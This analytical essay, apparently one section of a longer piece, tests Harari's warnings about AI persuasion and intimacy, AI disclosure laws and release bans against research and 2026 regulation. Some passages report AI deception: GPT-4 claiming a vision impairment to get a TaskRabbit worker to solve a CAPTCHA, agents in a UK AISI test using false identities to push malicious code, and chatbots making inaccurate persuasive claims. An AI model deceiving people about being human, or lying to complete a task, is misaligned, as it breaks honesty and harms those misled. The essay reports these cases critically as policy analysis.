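Two large studies published on 4 December 2025 measured how far chatbots can move political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again.

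A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which supports Harari's view that a machine that talks is more powerful than one that prints. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

In the *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar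 experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters moved by about 10 points. These effects are large compared with those of television advertisements, but someone can warm to Harris by four points and still vote for Trump.

Harari's mechanism requires the chatbot to be more persuasive when it uses what it knows about a person, and the evidence is mostly against him on this point. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalisation. The first gave the model the participant's initial rating and reasons. The second trained the model on past conversations and nine facts about each participant, such as age and party. The third used all this information to train a second system, which chose from several draft replies the one it predicted would most persuade that participant. On average, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points, and no version increased it by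 as much as one point.

Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points, more than any other strategy. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. Storytelling, which Harari treats as the source of human power, was less effective. In deep canvassing, a persuader asks sympathetically about the other person's experiences and listens without judging. This was the strategy most like talking to a confidant, and it did worse than simply instructing the model to be persuasive. Lin and colleagues likewise found that their chatbots persuaded with facts and evidence and made little use of sophisticated psychological techniques.

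The models' claims were often inaccurate. When told to argue from information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy does not seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination they could build would move people who disagreed by 26.5 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

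That is a serious danger, but it differs from the one Harari described because it requires no relationship. It is also cheap, since training a small open model to pick its most persuasive replies made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The finding about facts does not hold for every model. Newer tests show that an instruction to use information makes Claude and Grok more persuasive but makes GPT substantially less so. Personal details have also made AI more persuasive in another study. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on short debates with 900 people. When GPT-4 had its opponent's age, education, politics and similar details, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than against a human debater. Without those details, GPT-4 did about as well as a human. The study is much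 smaller than Hackenburg's, so it is little more than a reason to keep the question open.

Harari could fairly reply that none of these experiments tested the intimacy he was talking about. Nine facts about a person are far less than an AI could learn from a year of personal conversations. The participants were paid to talk to an unfamiliar AI that they owed nothing and had no reason to trust. An AI companion that someone has relied on through a divorce might sway their vote with one well-timed remark about which candidate seems kinder.

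Long relationships could also make persuasion harder. Fang and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots tend to echo their users' beliefs, and a company that depends on subscriptions has good reason not to change that. Users might soon leave a companion that began campaigning for a party they oppose. The decisive experiment would covertly have companions that people already love make political arguments, then compare the users' votes. A university ethics board is unlikely to approve it, but a company could run it without telling anyone.

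It is not yet clear how much political argument with a chatbot people will sit through when nobody is paying them. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their results.

### The 2024 election, the oracle and advertising

Harari asked his audience to imagine what AI could do to the 2024 US presidential race by mass-producing manifestos and fake news stories. No such mass-produced material is known to have decided an election. The most notorious incident was a robocall in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined cases from elections around the world and found that half had no deceptive purpose. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

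Because deepfakes are public and chatbot conversations are private, however, this evidence is little help in judging the kind of persuasion Lin and colleagues measured. Harari's prediction looks early as much as wrong. Before the November 2026 midterms, 21% of American adults told AP-NORC that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026).

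Those voters were exposed to errors as well as persuasion. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web.

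Harari's prediction about an AI "oracle" has held up much better. He said people were already coming to use a single AI adviser as the source of all the information they need. He was right that people would take their questions to AI. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. But hardly anyone gets all their information from one chatbot, and several chatbots compete for the same users.

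He then reasoned that nobody would need advertisements if they could ask the oracle what to buy, and that the whole advertising industry might collapse "within a very short time". Three and a half years later, the industry is larger than ever. WPP Media, which buys advertising for big companies, put global advertising revenue at $1.14 trillion for 2025, up 8.8% from 2024, and forecast another 7.1% growth in 2026.

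Harari was wrong to treat the AI oracle as a replacement for advertising, because it is an excellent place for advertisements. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in February 2026 and promised that they would not influence its answers. Harari's own speech had suggested this use, since a chatbot that uses friendship to sell "particular products" is an advertisement. If advertisers ever pay to influence the answers themselves, that would fulfil the warning he gave a minute before his failed forecast about advertising.

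### Harari's warning in 2026

Harari has continued to make this argument, with stronger warnings. In a February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he repeated that the battlefront was moving from attention to intimacy, and explained that a good friend can change a person's mind as almost nobody else can. He called children's relationships with AI perhaps the biggest psychological and social experiment in history. He also said, without giving evidence, that toddlers spend more time with AI than with their parents. In Jiménez Barca's July interview for *El País*, *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), he said that AI "could be a great manipulative psychopath".

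Harari has since become more hopeful about human control of AI. In Montreux, he said that nobody knew how to pull the plug anymore. In London in October 2026, he told the journalist Maria Ressa that "right now, we are still in control" and that the right decisions could keep it that way, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

His newest fear is that AI companions will campaign for themselves. He told *The Economist* in August that, unlike animals, which take no part in human debates about their welfare, an AI will know that its rights are being debated and will lead and manipulate the debate. *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that companions would be especially persuasive because they learn a user's history and emotional weak points through hours of conversation every day. Harari wants people to start resisting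 AI rights now, before AI is too deeply embedded in society. cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI*, a commentary on the same interview, adds that he wants an immediate ban on legal personhood for AI.

Lemoine's case is much better evidence for this fear than for the one about elections, because after talking to LaMDA he took up LaMDA's own cause. AI agents can also deceive people in pursuit of a goal without any intimacy. In a July 2026 assessment by the UK AI Security Institute, which 凤凰网 describes, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models created false identities and tried to persuade software developers to accept malicious code in order to complete a cybersecurity task.

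But a claim can be true even if the speaker would gain from it. Harari thinks AI might become conscious one day, and a conscious AI would have good reason to say so. If the public had learned to treat all such pleas as manipulation, it would ignore a true one. Eloquence isn't evidence either way, since a language model trained on human writing can describe suffering movingly whether or not it suffers. Settling the question will take evidence from outside the conversation about how the system works and why it produces those words.

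## The demand that AI disclose itself, and the call to halt releases

In Montreux, Harari said the first regulation he would suggest was "to make it mandatory for AI to disclose that it is an AI". He also said governments "must immediately ban the release" of any more revolutionary AI tools until developers had made them safe. He would let research continue, just as laboratories may study a dangerous virus if they keep it from escaping.

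The Economist essay proposes the same disclosure rule but not an immediate ban. It calls for rigorous safety checks before release and an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Such a regulator would need a law, staff and tests before it could refuse anything, so it could not have stopped releases at once, as a ban would have. Harari gave no reason for calling for an immediate ban on stage a day later.

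### Democracy as a conversation

Harari's case for disclosure starts from a definition of democracy as many people talking about what to do, unlike a dictatorship, where one person dictates. If he cannot tell whether he is talking to a human or an AI, he said, "that's the end of democracy", because meaningful public conversation has ended. In *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, a 2024 essay for *The New York Times*, he wrote that people who argue with a disguised bot waste their time and help it persuade them.

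This is too strong as it stands. An argument for rent control is no better or worse because a machine wrote it, and a reader who checks it may learn something without knowing who the author is. Hidden authorship also has a long history in democracies. Hamilton, Madison and Jay, for example, defended the American constitution under the name Publius.

Disguised bots do more damage to people's sense of how many others agree with them. One operator with 10,000 accounts looks like 10,000 citizens, and both voters and politicians use numbers like that to judge public opinion. The economist Pierre Lemieux, who attacked Harari's essay on Econlib in May 2023, conceded this in the comments, where he imagined 100 million bots all arguing for QAnon. A reader replied that people have too little attention for so much text, so most of the bots would have no audience. That is a good argument about standalone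 posts, but a bot that replies to people in threads they are already reading has their attention.

Harari's best example of an AI posing as a human comes from a test of GPT-4 before its release. The model hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a vision impairment. A rule requiring AI to disclose itself would forbid that lie.

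### Do bots have free speech?

When taking questions, Harari said that freedom of expression is a human right that bots do not have, so denying it to them "should be fine with everybody". He repeated the point in 2024 in reply to "tech giants and libertarians".

The argument is true of bots but overlooks the people behind them. A bot carries the speech of whoever runs it, perhaps a party, a company, or an activist who writes poorly in the local language, so a government that silences the bot silences them too. Harari's rule largely avoids this objection because it only requires the bot to disclose that it is an AI. The operator doesn't have to be named, so a dissident could run a labelled bot and stay anonymous.

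Enforcing disclosure is harder to reconcile with anonymity. *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), by the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, warns that a person whose account is accused of being a bot may be able to disprove it only by revealing their identity. Technical methods of proving that a user is human have their own drawbacks. Mollman (2023), in *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail'*, mentions Worldcoin, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scans people's irises for this purpose. Harari has not said how much human anonymity he would give up to identify bots.

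### An older idea

The computer scientist Toby Walsh had proposed much the same rule in *Turing's Red Flag* in 2016. He took the name from an 1865 British law that required someone carrying a red flag to walk in front of a motor vehicle. Walsh wanted designers to make autonomous systems hard to mistake for anything else, and to have them identify themselves at the start of any interaction.

A narrower law that California passed in 2018 prohibits using a bot to mislead people into thinking it is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator can comply by disclosing that it is a bot. In April 2021 the European Commission's draft AI Act included a general duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Harari was therefore wrong to write in 2024 that nobody had bothered to outlaw fake humans.

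The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the most similar case in his May 2023 *Atlantic* article *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, which quotes the closing joke of Harari's *Economist* essay. Dennett compared fake people to fake money and wanted severe penalties for making them and for passing them on. He also suggested a watermark like the pattern on banknotes that copying machines recognise.

Harari used the comparison with money himself that July, at a United Nations conference in Geneva. According to Mollman, he said that anyone who fakes people, or allows fake people on a platform without effective countermeasures, should go to prison for 20 years. He would still let companies make the bots. He said an AI doctor could be very helpful, provided patients knew it was not human. Vanham and Gordon (2023) report in *'Sapiens' author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust* that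 he also wanted AI developers to spend a minimum amount on safety.

In Geneva, Harari proposed twenty years in prison for failing to moderate a website, a very harsh sentence that he introduced with a joke about not executing anybody. The serious part was that he now held developers and platforms responsible, whereas in Montreux he had placed the duty on "AI", which cannot go to prison.

### Training an AI in the basement

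An editor in the Montreux audience agreed with regulation but asked how it could work. He said people can easily train an AI in a basement, while hardly anyone can build a nuclear reactor in one. He also worried that regulation might block access to the public information AI learns from.

Harari replied that there are always trade-offs and that governments first need time to work out what rules they want. He said powerful AI still took more money and computing power than hackers working at home had. The arms race would make global rules very difficult, he added, but some rules, such as requiring AI to disclose itself, benefit a country even if it adopts them alone. The EU or the United States could protect its own public conversation even if an authoritarian regime refused to adopt the rule. He did not answer the question about open information.

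He was right about training the largest models. Lemieux, a critic of his proposals, put the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million. But the operator of a deceptive bot doesn't need to train such a model. The operator can download an open model, cheaply train it to be more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, and remove any instruction to disclose. The rule therefore works best on the large companies, which are the least likely to run anonymous propaganda accounts.

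### The law in late 2026

The EU now has a disclosure rule close to the one Harari wanted. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

The European Parliament had adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus in June. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses its changes to the Act as more cosmetic than real, a way for Brussels to gain time. The Omnibus left Article 50's date for chatbot disclosure unchanged and delayed only a separate duty, to put machine-readable marks in AI output, for systems already on the market. That delay ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

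The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* lists Utah, California, Colorado and Maine among the states that have passed or amended chatbot disclosure laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on AI companions. These laws are already in force in New York, California and Hawaii, and the other nine start in 2027. Many require repeated reminders to users. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that these are due every three hours or, for minors, every hour, depending on the state.

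The newest state laws go well beyond disclosure. On 28 October New York's governor signed a ban on twelve kinds of "unsafe" companion chatbot behaviour with children, starting on 1 January 2027. These include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. A court case could end with the chatbot shut down and its data destroyed, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. California had passed a law in September that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

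China's rules contradict Harari's guess about authoritarian regimes. Its regulation on "deep synthesis" took effect in January 2023, three months before the speech, and requires conspicuous labels on AI content that might confuse the public, including simulated human conversation. Since September 2025 China has also required hidden labels in the file data identifying the service that produced the content, and platforms must check for these labels. In December 2025 the internet regulator proposed requiring human-like chatbots to disclose that they are AI and prompt users to take a break after two hours.

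Dictatorships evidently have their own reasons to want AI labels, which help them trace who made what. Disclosure may be useful to an open society, but it may not be what makes that society open.

### A political bot under the EU rules

Suppose a political consultancy in Lisbon uses an AI agent to argue with voters about rents through a social media account called Anna. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how Article 50 would apply and list bots on social networks among the systems it covers.

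The main duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. If the consultancy built the agent for itself, or modified someone else's and runs it under its own name, the consultancy is the provider. If it rented a finished agent, the agent's maker must have designed it to identify itself wherever it is likely to interact with people. The consultancy could not rely on the exception for obvious machines, because the Commission limits it to cases where an average person would have almost no doubt. Every voter must get notice that Anna is an AI by their first exchange with it, and again if they ask what it is.

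The European Commission also expects AI agents to reveal the person they are acting for. This goes further than Harari's proposal, which would let operators stay anonymous. Naming the operator also answers the objection that bots carry their operators' speech. However, Article 50 only requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice might disagree with them.

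A second rule covers Anna's public posts. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write published text on matters of public interest must label it. Here that duty falls on the consultancy, whether or not it built the agent. The consultancy can omit the label if a competent person checks the substance, including the facts, and not just the spelling, and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

A determined campaigner has easier ways to avoid disclosure. If a supporter asks a chatbot for arguments and pastes them into her own account, the first rule does not apply because voters are not interacting directly with an AI. If she acts only for herself and not for the campaign, the second does not apply either. The draft guidelines were stricter about personal use. Conventus Law described an example from the draft in which someone who shares a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise his policies cannot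 claim the exemption. The final text exempts individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media.

If the social network only hosts Anna, it has no duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages it to preserve labels and other EU laws may apply. This is the largest difference from Harari's Geneva proposal, which would have punished the platform.

A market surveillance authority in each member state is mainly responsible for enforcement. The EU's AI Office takes over when one company provides both the model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large platform, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Anyone may complain. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company. A consultancy with a turnover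 of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000, which might not deter a well-funded campaign.

### Does disclosure work?

Voters will complain about Anna only if they suspect it is a bot, and people are bad at spotting bots. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, tested this in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a model for five minutes and then decided which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Without that instruction the figure was 36%, but the operator of a disguised bot would give the instruction.

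Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some posing as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum already prohibited undisclosed AI, but without a way to detect violations, such a rule depends on the honesty of the people using the AI. According to the researchers' draft paper, no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers told them.

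Labeling a message as AI-generated informs people but does not necessarily protect them from being persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI, others saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and a third group saw no label. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect or how accurate people thought the messages were.

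The label succeeded in informing people. They knew the source, or thought they did, and still judged the argument, as a supporter of democracy might hope. The result is disappointing only to someone who expected the label to make the argument less persuasive. The messages were single texts on policies such as payments to student athletes, so the result may not extend to a long conversation or to a source the reader already distrusts. Kleinert and colleagues did find that people felt less close to an AI when they knew it was one.

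Users of AI companions already know they are talking to an AI. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that repeated reminders may do little for these users and could harm some. People sometimes confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them as a person might, and reminding isolated users that their only confidant is unreal could deepen their distress. The paper draws on earlier research and does not test the hourly reminders themselves, so it is more a reason to test the new state laws than to repeal them.

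One of Harari's own examples shows that telling people they are talking to an AI does not necessarily protect them. In the 2024 essay, Harari recalls Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. Chail had exchanged 5,280 messages with Sarai, a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he treated as his girlfriend. When he told it his plan, it replied, "That's very wise." Replika sells its chatbots openly as AI, so a disclosure rule would have changed nothing. A rule about what a companion chatbot may encourage, like New York's for children, at least addresses the kind of encouragement Chail received.

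Disclosure is still worth requiring, because it places little burden on honest companies and makes it unlawful to pass off large numbers of machines as citizens. But Harari expected too much of it when he proposed it as the first defence against machines that win people's affection.

### The release ban

No government adopted the general ban on releases, and companies have kept releasing more powerful models since 2023. Harari never defined "revolutionary" or "safe", and a ban would depend on both definitions. The comparison with medicines is of limited help because researchers can count side effects during a drug trial, while the harms he feared most, to culture and public debate, would appear only after millions of people had used a model.

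Lemieux objected on political grounds in a piece on Econlib. He thought state control of AI would let governments use it against disobedient individuals, and that the risk was lower if many people and institutions had it. His warning about governments is reasonable, but wide access also gives AI to swindlers and propagandists. A ban on release alone has a related weakness, since the companies that developed the strongest models could keep using them privately.

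Harari had expected a different objection, that slower releases would help dictatorships overtake democracies. He answered that chaos is the greater danger, because dictatorships can contain it more easily than democracies can. That may be true of public debate, but it does not address a government's worry about falling behind in weapons or industry.

His milder proposal, requiring approval before release, has lasted better. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require it for advanced models in the United States, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer. The act is one of three major proposals before Congress, none of them law, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

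Harari has since changed the limits he wants governments to set on AI. In his 2023 Montreux speech, he objected to releasing AI but accepted research, which he thought was safe inside the laboratory. When Maria Ressa asked him in October 2026 whether AI development should stop or pause, he said that this was "obviously not what we advocate", according to The Nerve. He wanted people to use existing AI in medicine and transport, and companies to give up the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He therefore now objects to some laboratory work.
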